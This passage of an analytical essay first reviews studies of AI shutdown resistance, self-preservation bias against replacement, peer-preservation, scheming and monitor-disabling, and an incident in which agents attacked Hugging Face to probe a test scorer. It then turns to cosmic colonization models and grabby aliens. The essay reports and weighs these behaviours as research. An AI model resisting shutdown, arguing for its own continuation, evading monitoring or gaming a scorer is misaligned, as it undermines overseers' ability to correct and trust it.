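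Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. A model cannot both finish its problems and accept shutdown, and it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown entirely once the researchers clarified the instructions. The models also complied when the researchers told them a more capable system would replace them.

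This is good evidence that these models do not value survival for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. An agent that resists only because it wants to finish its maths problems behaves just like the planter with its forest. The results with clearer instructions show that these agents also care about obeying their operators, and that this can outweigh finishing the task.

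How reassuring this is depends on where an agent's goals come from. If they come from its instructions, operators can tell it to prioritise shutdown each time they start it. If training has given it goals that persist between jobs, a new instruction may not override them. Grok 4's 67 per cent shows that an instruction that seems clear to a human reader can still fail.

### Arguing for one's own replacement

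Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of conflicting orders by asking models for advice. They told a model that it was the system currently in use, showed it test scores for itself and a better replacement, and asked whether to switch. They then showed the same model the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. They counted a model as biased in a scenario if it recommended keeping the old system when told it was that system, but recommended switching when told it was the replacement.

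Thirteen of the 23 models contradicted themselves this way in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. In the role of the old system, biased models often brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned, then dismissed the same costs in the role of the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to judge as an outsider. Those judgments matched the ones made as the replacement much more closely than the ones made as the old system, so most of the bias came from old systems resisting replacement.

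This bias is far more common across developers than the shortcuts were, but it doesn't clearly serve a task, since the models had no job that staying in use would help them do better. A model that speaks as a product may argue for that product only as a debater argues for an assigned side.

The effect of reasoning is also evidence against instrumental convergence. If the bias came from reasoning that survival is useful, more reasoning should strengthen it. Instead, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave contradictory answers in 70 per cent of scenarios with little reasoning and 38 per cent with a lot. More reasoning may also help models detect that they are being tested, which could explain some of the drop. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate of contradiction fell from 33 to 20 per cent.

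A low rate can also have causes other than good judgement. In a version with real products, Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival in at least half the trials, including rivals with worse published scores.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. Instrumental convergence predicts this only if the other model's survival helps with the task. If it doesn't, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation.

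### Goals that arise from a task

The thesis is about agents that pursue goals, so giving a model a stronger goal should make the behaviour more common. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports that scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, rose sharply when models had an explicit long-term goal. With such a goal, the four models schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of tests, and adding pressure raised the rate only slightly. Chin describes a similar pattern in Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when it was strongly instructed to pursue a goal, and in less than 1 per cent without those instructions.

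Both results suggest that goals matter more than threats, as the thesis implies. But the researchers supplied the goals, so neither result shows how often agents would acquire long-term goals in normal use.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had given them this aim. The agents had many different tasks, but the same scorer would mark every task, so understanding it would help all of them.

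This is close to what the thesis predicts, except that the agents were all trying to get a passing score. The incident shows agents adopting the same means for different tasks, but not for very different final goals. We also cannot estimate how often agents behave this way from a single incident that people investigated because it went wrong.

### From present agents to superintelligence

Thorstad accepts that some present systems resist shutdown and that some future ones probably will, but he argues that this gives little reason to expect resistance when an agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The maths task involved no significant harm and was only one task in one study. Resistance was largely limited to one of the 13 models, and clearer instructions seem to remove it. He thinks the results for the other 12 could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

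The later experiments weaken his objection about relying on a single task, but the low rates they found mostly support his caution. His point about harm is reasonable, since an agent that cares about people has more reason to accept shutdown when lives are at stake than when it is solving maths problems. But whether a superintelligence would care about people is the main point in dispute.

Low rates are also weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Present agents mostly do short jobs in which extra resources help little. Azarm and colleagues warn that their series of ten tasks, with at most 25 turns each, may have been too short for instrumental convergence to appear. An agent planning for decades would have many more uses for money and computers, and a superintelligence could succeed at things that present agents would be foolish to try. A superintelligence would also be better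 at recognising tests, so its good behaviour in a test would reveal less.

Forecasters also cannot assume that more training will push agents steadily in one direction. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The later stages used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software could check, such as maths and coding problems. At the first stage tested, 25 per cent of the model's responses contained instrumental reasoning, such as reasons to evade shutdown. The share rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 per cent by the end.

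Someone extrapolating from the early stages would have expected a further rise. The exact percentages are uncertain, because two AI judges agreed on only 69 per cent of responses on average. The prompts also tested what the model wrote, not what it did with tools. Learning to solve maths problems is also very different from learning to run a company for ten years.

Bayes' theorem shows how far such evidence should move a forecaster. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance that training will leave a superintelligence's goals unconstrained, and that rates as low as today's are 90 per cent likely if training will constrain those goals and 60 per cent likely if it will not. The second figure is high because weak agents with short jobs would mostly behave well anyway. The forecaster's estimate falls only to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14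 per cent.

Tests would be more informative if the agents worked for weeks, had a lot to gain from power and did not suspect they were being tested. If low rates in those tests were still 90 per cent likely for agents with constrained goals but only 10 per cent likely for agents without such goals, finding them would reduce the forecaster's estimate of the probability that agents lack constrained goals from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

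## How far and how fast a civilization could spread

Most of the matter and energy that a resource-seeking superintelligence might want lies outside the Solar System. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that such a mind would start a wave of colonization. Researchers can use physics and some guesses about engineering to estimate how far that wave could go. It is much harder to forecast whether anyone would start it, because that depends on motives.

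### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task. Living things already copy themselves and think, so under these assumptions people could eventually build self-copying machines run by AI.

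The project starts with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures much of its light. Mercury supplies the material. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power goes to launching material into space, and turning the material into working collectors takes five years.

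On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors gathers enough energy in five years to launch the material for about 670 more. Six such rounds would complete the sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves calculate that it would take 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

Because growth is exponential, most of the details have little effect on the result. If the collectors worked only a tenth as well, each round would multiply them by 67 instead of 670, and the job would take about 46 years. Full automation matters much more, because if each new collector needed human workers, growth would stop when the workers ran out.

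### Stopping at the other end

Electromagnetic launchers near the Sun could accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel to stop but not to depart. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part that has to arrive, weighs 30 grams. They support this small figure by pointing out that an acorn can weigh one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making acorns.

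If *v* is the speed to lose, as a fraction of the speed of light, and *u* measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel, the probe's mass before braking is

30 grams × exp(artanh(*v*)/*u*)

Since *u* is 0.57 for antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.040 for nuclear fission, the choice of fuel makes an enormous difference.

| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
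| 50 per cent of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80 per cent | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99 per cent | 3 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg consider fission probes at 50 per cent of light speed, fusion probes at 80 per cent and antimatter probes at 99 per cent.

### The energy bill

Some probes would hit dust on the way. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would strike with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds.

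| Launch speed | Farthest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 per cent | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99 per cent | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title of "Eternity in six hours" are the time needed to collect the energy to launch probes with fusion rockets. About 1.5 billion probes, each needing 9 × 10²⁰ joules, require 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The Dyson swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into power and the launchers waste half of that, which leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. At that rate, collecting the energy takes about 21,600 seconds. Building the launchers would take longer, and the farthest probes would travel for many billions of years.

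A much heavier replicator would not change the conclusion. In 1980, Robert Freitas used very cautious assumptions to design a 500-tonne replicator. Sending this design instead would take up to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still very short compared with the journey.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust their most vulnerable assumptions, because their results depend exponentially on both. Halving *u* for fission would raise the mass of the slowest probe from 31 tonnes to 32 million tonnes. Ten times as much dangerous dust would raise the number of probes needed per galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed from about 31 to roughly 700 trillion. The same amount of dust would require at most about 1,000 probes per galaxy at the lower speeds, so a dustier universe would favour slower travel.

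### Why most galaxies are out of reach

However good its engineering, a civilization could not spread without limit, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but the distances to other groups keep growing and will eventually double every 12 billion years (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*).

Suppose cosmic distances already doubled every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, a light ray would cross 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years. Galaxies would then be twice as far apart, so the ray would cross only 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion years, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. The total approaches 17.3 billion light years but never exceeds it, so a galaxy beyond that distance would stay out of reach forever.

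The expansion has not quite settled into this pattern, and Ord's more exact figure is 16.5 billion light years. The sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. Cosmologists call its edge the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, and we see them as they were long ago.

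The expansion of the universe also slows anything that coasts. Ord estimates that this can cut a probe's range by up to half, and Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast the whole way. If probes travelling at 50 per cent of light speed instead stopped to refuel and regain speed, they could reach half of Ord's distance, or about 8.3 billion light years. That would raise the number of galaxies within reach from 116 million to about a billion. The number also depends on what counts as a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones, and Ord's total implies about two and a half times as many in the same volume.

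About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but a delay of a million years would lose only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by even one part in five billion. A forecaster can therefore infer very little from this loss about when expansion would begin.

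These limits assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model behind that assumption. They depend on *w*, the ratio of pressure to energy density in dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. The standard model sets *w* at −1. Heyl calculates in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that the limit moves farther away as *w* rises and disappears at −1/3.

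### Why anyone would go

All the figures so far are calculations, though some rest on guesses about future engineering. None of them shows that a civilization would want to spread.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) starts from the argument that most superintelligences would seek resources. Even if advanced species tended to give up worldly gain, Olson argues, a carelessly designed AI could start expanding by accident. One such failure would be enough, but only if the AI cared about what happens in distant galaxies, because they can hardly power anything at home. The AI would also have to be extremely patient. If it discounted the future by a millionth each year, it would value a galaxy reached in a billion years at about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of its full worth.

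Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one group within a civilization would be enough to start its expansion, even if the civilization as a whole did not want to expand. They suggest people who want to fill the universe with happy lives, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and dissidents who want to escape. With a millionth of the swarm's power, such a group could collect the energy it needs in about 700 years, compared with six hours for the whole swarm.

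If a society contained 1,000 groups, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of launching, the chance that at least one would launch would be 99.996 per cent. But the groups would not be independent if one authority could stop them all. If there were a 30 per cent chance that an authority would stop every group, the chance of a launch could not exceed 70 per cent, however many groups there were.

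Armstrong and Sandberg mainly wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than it seemed, because civilizations in millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach us. To explain this absence by motives, we would have to assume that every one of those civilizations chose not to spread, which is implausible. But a forecast that humanity's descendants will spread concerns only one civilization, so a single decision to stay home could make it wrong.

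### Burning the cosmic commons

If many groups left, competition might determine how they behaved. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who hop between "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds, most of which die on the way. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it.

Suppose a colony at the frontier waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds. If one in 100 survives, the colony has ten successors. Another colony launches 200 seeds sooner and has two successors. Its descendants are fewer, but they still multiply and are farther ahead. A third colony can overtake them by launching even earlier or building faster seeds. This continues until colonies have no surplus left to give up for speed and an average of one seed per colony survives.

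Settlers at the frontier spend everything on speed because those who spent on anything else have fallen behind, which Hanson calls a selection effect. A forecaster can predict this without knowing what the first settlers wanted. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the frontier, so large amounts of resources there would go unused. He also finds that colonies don't launch seeds until their own growth begins to slow. If the first settlers followed the same strategy, they would not leave the Solar System in earnest until economic growth had slowed.

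The derivation is mathematical, but it assumes that settlers have varied aims, colonies are independent and the process lasts many generations. The programmer Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), an email to a discussion list, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

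Armstrong and Sandberg's design weakens the last assumption, because their probes fly straight to distant galaxies and need only two or three stages to reach every star. Suppose 1 per cent of settlers care only about speed, and this gives them 10 per cent more successors per generation than the others. They would make up 1.2 per cent of settlers after two generations and about 99 per cent after 100. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on many short hops. *Space races*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Sandberg's design, acknowledges that the design was not optimised for speed and that internal competition might lead to different strategies.

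### Staying home

Several researchers have argued that advanced civilizations would not spread far. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who expected aggressive societies to destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could colonize much of the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes more recent proposals. Sergey Popov argues that civilizations will leave major decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggest that civilizations that grow too fast collapse, while the survivors expand slowly or not at all. John Smart expects civilizations to turn inward, towards ever denser computing.

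Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished work on dismantling planets inspired the Mercury calculation, thought advanced life would come to prefer being invisible and would not want to spread. In an email, Hanson (2003) accused him of projecting his own desires onto aliens and argued that, unless someone had unified control over the universe, the preferences that produced the most descendants would prevail. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson similarly expects settlers who travel slowly or choose not to replicate to be outnumbered by the rest.

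This answers Bradbury only if selection has competing groups to act on. If a singleton decided to stay home and could enforce that, nobody would outbreed it. Hanson (2008) himself wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

Control would get harder with distance. Ord calculates that a probe more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region could never return or send a report home. About seven eighths of the region's volume lies beyond that distance. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that our descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so people might want to settle some rules for all of them beforehand. An authority that allowed expansion would have to build its rules into the probes before launch. Armstrong and Sandberg think their design would make this easier, since there would be few generations of probes in which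 aims could drift.

An authority that opposed colonization might still expand. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that if it could not stop every would-be colonist from leaving home, its best option would be to get everywhere first by sending "police probes" to prevent anyone else from settling. The probes would not need to use the galaxies for anything.

### Expanding quietly

A civilization could therefore spread widely while changing very little. Ivliev, an independent researcher, predicts that successful expansion will look like this. He argues that once AI can run and extend industry in space, sending backups to other stars will be so cheap and useful that some civilizations will do it. The backups would carry scientific records, genomes and instruments, and most would lie dormant for long periods.

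Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed. It needs 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to reach that speed, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would provide one probe for each of 10,000 nearby star systems. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. Crossing the galaxy would take about ten million years.

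He concludes that probably no old civilization with this ability arose close enough to reach us. If one did, he expects that it left small, inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids rather than giant structures around stars.

The energy and travel times are straightforward calculations, but the case for sending backups also depends on what a civilization values. Ivliev argues that sending them is rational if *pV* is greater than their cost, *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at home and *V* is the value the civilization places on its long-term survival and heritage. *V* is an assumption about motive, and a civilization that did not care whether a distant copy outlived it would gain nothing by sending one. The comparison also leaves out the chance of a backup becoming a rival.

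The prediction that expansion would be quiet has less support. Ivliev thinks a careful AI would limit replication, avoid disturbing living planets and waste little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg agree that hiding would be fairly easy, since we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy. But Ivliev also argues that we can't count on every civilization refusing to expand, because civilizations have different values and one exception could seed a large region. By the same reasoning, one civilization that did not mind being seen could fill a large region with visible structures. An authority strong enough to stop its own civilization from building them could also stop it from expanding at all.

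## Models of many expanding civilizations

If advanced civilizations usually expand, some may already have done so, because the universe is 13.8 billion years old and Earth has existed for only the last third of that time. A forecast about our descendants therefore affects what we should expect the universe to look like today. Nobody seems to have taken over our galaxy, and we have appeared now rather than much earlier or later. Several researchers have used these two facts to estimate how common expanding civilizations are and when we would meet one.

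Michael Hart (1975) and Frank Tipler (1980) originally made the argument about our own galaxy. Self-copying probes could have crossed it many times over, so the absence of any on Earth suggested to them that nobody in the galaxy had ever launched one. Tipler thought that most of the universe should be full by now too, but Kipping (2026) points out in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that Tipler never did the calculation for an expanding universe.

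### How full the universe could be

Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, uses two numbers to describe a universe with many expanding civilizations. The first is the speed *v* at which each civilization's territory grows, as a fraction of the speed of light. Olson uses the same speed for all of them because he expects them to reach similar limits on technology. The second is α, the peak rate at which expanding civilizations appear, measured as the number per billion years in a cube of space a billion light years on a side. The rate changes over cosmic history with the number of suitable planets, which Olson takes to be Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old that have had no nearby gamma-ray burst (an explosion that can cause mass extinction) in the last 200 million years.

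A galaxy is still unclaimed only if no civilization started near enough and early enough to have reached it. Let *X* be the average number of civilizations that would have reached a given galaxy by now. If civilizations start independently, the chance that none has reached it is e^(−*X*), so the share of the universe already claimed is 1 − e^(−*X*).

In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) calculates that *X* is now about 1,268α*v*³. Civilizations expanding at half the speed of light would hold half the universe today if α were about 0.0044, which is one new civilization every billion years in a sphere with a radius of 3.8 billion light years.

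If civilizations change how their galaxies look, we could see those whose light has had time to reach us but whose probes have not. Their average number is 1,268α(1 − *v*³). The table applies this formula to a universe that is half full.

| Expansion speed | Average number of visible civilizations |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of light speed | 690 |
| 50 per cent | 4.9 |
| 90 per cent | 0.26 |
| 99 per cent | 0.02 |

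Astronomical models give the shape of the appearance rate over time, but they leave α almost completely unknown. Olson estimates α from when humanity arose. In his model, if there were no expanding civilizations, we would arrive slightly earlier than the average civilization at our stage. As α rises, galaxies fill up sooner and fewer civilizations can arise after us, so our arrival becomes average and then late. He tries values of α that make our arrival time average, unusually late, or as likely as possible.

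In Olson's 27 scenarios, the nearest visible territory typically covers between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sky and would probably be about a billion light years away. Another of his papers, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), acknowledges that the appearance rate is a rough approximation and that the modelling is also consistent with there being no expanding civilizations.

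Kipping simplifies the model further. He gives every galaxy the same constant chance of launching a wave of expansion, starting when the universe was 4.5 billion years old. At a tenth of light speed, the waves would fill half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Raising the launch rate tenfold takes the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full, because *X* rises from 0.69 to 6.9. Nobody knows the rate to within a factor of ten, or even a million, so we cannot use this calculation to determine how full the universe is without further evidence.

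### Why the chance of success rises as *T*ⁿ

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) look for that evidence in the history of life on Earth. They use a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, in which evolution had to get through a few hard steps before it could produce humans. A step is hard if it would take much longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Common candidates include the origin of life and of complex cells.

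Take a planet that stays habitable for *T* billion years and needs two hard steps. The first has a small constant chance *r*₁ of happening in each billion years, and the second has a chance *r*₂ once the first has happened. The chance that the first step happens in a short interval d*t* at time *t* is about *r*₁d*t*. The second step then has *T* − *t* billion years left, and its chance of happening in that time is about *r*₂(*T* − *t*). Adding up over all the times at which the first step could happen gives

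∫₀ᵀ *r*₁*r*₂(*T* − *t*) d*t* = *r*₁*r*₂*T*²/2

Each extra step requires another integration, which adds another power of *T*. For *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all is *r*₁*r*₂…*r*ₙ*T*ⁿ/*n*!. When we compare planets that differ only in how long they last, everything except *T*ⁿ cancels. Doubling the time available makes success four times as likely with two hard steps and 64 times as likely with six.

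In the model, on the rare planets that complete all the steps, every set of times in the right order is equally likely, so the steps fall like *n* random points on a line. On average they divide the available time into *n* + 1 equal parts, even if some steps are far harder than others.

Medical researchers use the same mathematics to model cancer, which typically requires six or seven mutations in one cell, and data on when cancers occur fit the power law. That is good evidence for the reasoning, but it doesn't show that human evolution involved hard steps.

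### The grabby-aliens model

In the model of Hanson and colleagues, a grabby civilization lasts, expands at a constant speed shared by all such civilizations, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents others from arising there. If no other civilization reaches a given galaxy first, the chance that a grabby civilization has started there by time *t* after the Big Bang rises as (*t*/*k*)ⁿ. The model has three parameters: the expansion speed, the power *n* and the constant *k*, which sets how often civilizations start.

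Hanson and colleagues estimate the power *n* from Earth's history. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into that period, and about 1.1 billion years remain before complex life becomes impossible. If Earth's history contains *e* hard steps, each of these intervals should be about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years long. The time remaining implies 3.9 steps, and the time before life appeared implies 12.5. They use 6 as their middle value for *n* and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. Long delays in evolution would lower *n*, and hard steps that happened before Earth formed or are still ahead of us would raise it.

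Hanson and colleagues use the present date to estimate how often civilizations start. Changing *k* multiplies all the dates in the model by the same factor, so one known date is enough to fix the scale. They treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start, which determines the rate to within roughly a factor of two.

In these models, the estimate of expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no altered regions in the sky. If a civilization starts a billion light years away, its light reaches us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. At half the speed of light, its probes take another billion years to arrive, and anyone on Earth in the meantime could see it. At 90 per cent of light speed, the interval is only about 110 million years.

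In the model, grabby civilizations hold between a third and a half of the universe when a typical new one starts, and any territory visible from there would usually look much larger than the full Moon. If they expanded slowly, we would expect to see some. If they expand fast, they soon take over most places from which they can be seen, so civilizations like ours mainly arise where none are visible yet. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

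The inference fails if expansion barely changes how a galaxy looks. Hanson and colleagues accept that they could not estimate the speed in that case. Ivliev, who expects expansion to be quiet, argues that their model would then mainly limit estimates of how densely such civilizations are spread.

After fitting all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They expect each to eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table shows how two choices of parameters affect the dates. Each range covers the middle half of the results.

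| | Power of 6, half of light speed | Power of 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a grabby civilization, in billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time until it could meet another, in billions of years | 0.5 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

A higher power bunches the start dates together. Civilizations then have less time to grow before they meet, so each ends up with fewer galaxies.

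Hanson and colleagues also use the model to calculate how common quiet civilizations, which do not expand or do not last, must be before we should expect one near us. With a power of 6, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one before we should expect our galaxy ever to have contained another civilization. Before we should expect one to be active there now, there must be more than ten million, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years. If humanity is typical, these ratios are also the odds against our descendants becoming grabby. Someone who thinks we have a good chance of spreading through space should therefore expect to find no other civilizations in the galaxy.

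### Using our date even if we never expand

Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a sample of when grabby civilizations start, even though humanity may never become grabby. They compare this to judging the gravity of a strange planet. A visitor who watches how things bounce might work out that she could jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth. She could then infer that gravity there is about as strong as on Mars, even if she never jumps.

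Similarly, the useful fact is when a civilization in our position could start expanding. Hanson and colleagues assume that if humanity becomes grabby, it will do so within about ten million years, which would barely change the date from today's 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

The reasoning assumes that the share of civilizations that expand stays about the same over cosmic history. If later civilizations were much more likely to expand than earlier ones, grabby civilizations would tend to start later than civilizations like ours appear, and treating our date as typical would make them seem more common than they are. Olson makes the same assumption, arguing that whether a civilization expands depends almost entirely on local events. That seems reasonable, though nobody has data on it.

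The date of humanity's appearance can set the scale of the model, but it does not by itself show that grabby civilizations exist. To argue that they exist, Hanson and colleagues rely on the claim that humanity appeared surprisingly early.

### Whether humanity is early

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets also stay habitable longer, those planets are much more likely to complete the hard steps that lead to an advanced civilization. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth is 100⁶, or a trillion, times as likely to complete them eventually. Almost all civilizations should then appear in the distant future. In nearly every version of the calculation by Hanson and colleagues in which some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of civilizations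 appear as early as ours did.

Grabby civilizations would explain our early arrival by imposing a deadline. If they soon fill the universe, no civilization can arise in empty space after that, however long its star lasts. We would then be early compared with the civilizations that would arise if the universe stayed empty, but not compared with those that arise before the deadline.

A simpler explanation is that small, long-lived stars are bad places for life, because their planets may always keep the same side towards the star and flares may damage their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth, and point out that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. But by their own figures, if there are six hard steps and no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, as many as 10.6 per cent of civilizations could appear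 before us. Being that early would be a mild coincidence that hardly requires aliens to explain it.

The Sun gives some support to this explanation. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that if the hard-steps model is right, we would be unlikely to orbit a yellow star unless planets with one side locked towards their star are uninhabitable. A deadline would also make our yellow star less surprising, because a small star's extra trillions of years don't matter if the universe fills up first. But small stars would still outnumber stars like the Sun, so the deadline does not fully explain why we orbit one.

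### Whether there were any hard steps

When Hanson and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) have since argued in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps.

Carter started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, he argued, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He also thought it implausible that evolution would take about as long as a star lasts, since the two processes are unrelated. He concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, and that we are a rare exception. He considered the possibility that something had delayed us, but dismissed it because he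 could think of no particular reason for a delay.

Mills and colleagues think geology can explain why humans appeared so late. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has stayed above that level for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen. If each stage of evolution became likely soon after the environment allowed it, luck isn't needed to explain our late arrival.

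Supporters of hard steps also point out that each candidate step seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other instances may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into photosynthetic structures only once, until they found that an amoeba had done it separately about 100 million years ago. Only three species with this trait are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody would recognise them in the fossil record. The first success may also prevent later ones, for example if early life used up the resources that a second origin would need.

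The timing of the candidate steps is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. The gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues accept that this fits the model's prediction of even spacing, but the model predicts even spacing only on average. Four gaps between random points would all be within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten, so the candidate steps are more regular than we would expect from the model.

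Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted hard steps. They also accept that the rise of oxygen could have been an unlikely event, which would make it a geological hard step. Hanson and colleagues' model still works with some delays, which shorten the time available but leave the power law intact. It would fail if delays explained everything, because there would then be no power law.

Without hard steps, humanity would no longer look very early, so the main evidence that grabby civilizations exist would disappear. The estimates of how full the universe is and when we would meet another civilization would also lose their basis. Kipping's result that a very low launch rate is enough to fill the universe would still hold, because it doesn't depend on hard steps.

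### Rival rules for reasoning from our own existence

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a rule that philosophers still dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers of our kind who actually exist, which favours theories that make us typical. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers in our situation exist. If one theory predicts a thousand civilizations like ours and another predicts one, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the first theory by a thousand.

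Under self-sampling, we can infer almost nothing about how full the universe is from the fact that we live in free space. Kipping explains that observers like us arise only in free space, and would do so even in a universe that was 99.9 per cent full. Any estimate must therefore rest on the date at which we exist, as Olson's earlier estimates do.

Self-indication gives a definite answer without the hard-steps model. If a fixed share of civilizations like ours go on to expand, a higher appearance rate means more civilizations like ours in each region of free space, but less free space. The number now living in free space is proportional to *X*e^(−*X*). This is 0.09 when *X* is 0.1, reaches its maximum of 0.37 when *X* is 1, and falls to 0.0005 when *X* is 10. At the maximum, the universe is 63 per cent full.

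Olson used the same rule to predict what we should see. Before taking our existence into account, he gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of the appearance rate. The chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth is then 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at nine tenths. The details of cosmology and planet formation cancel out, so this prediction depends much less on astronomical assumptions than the others do.

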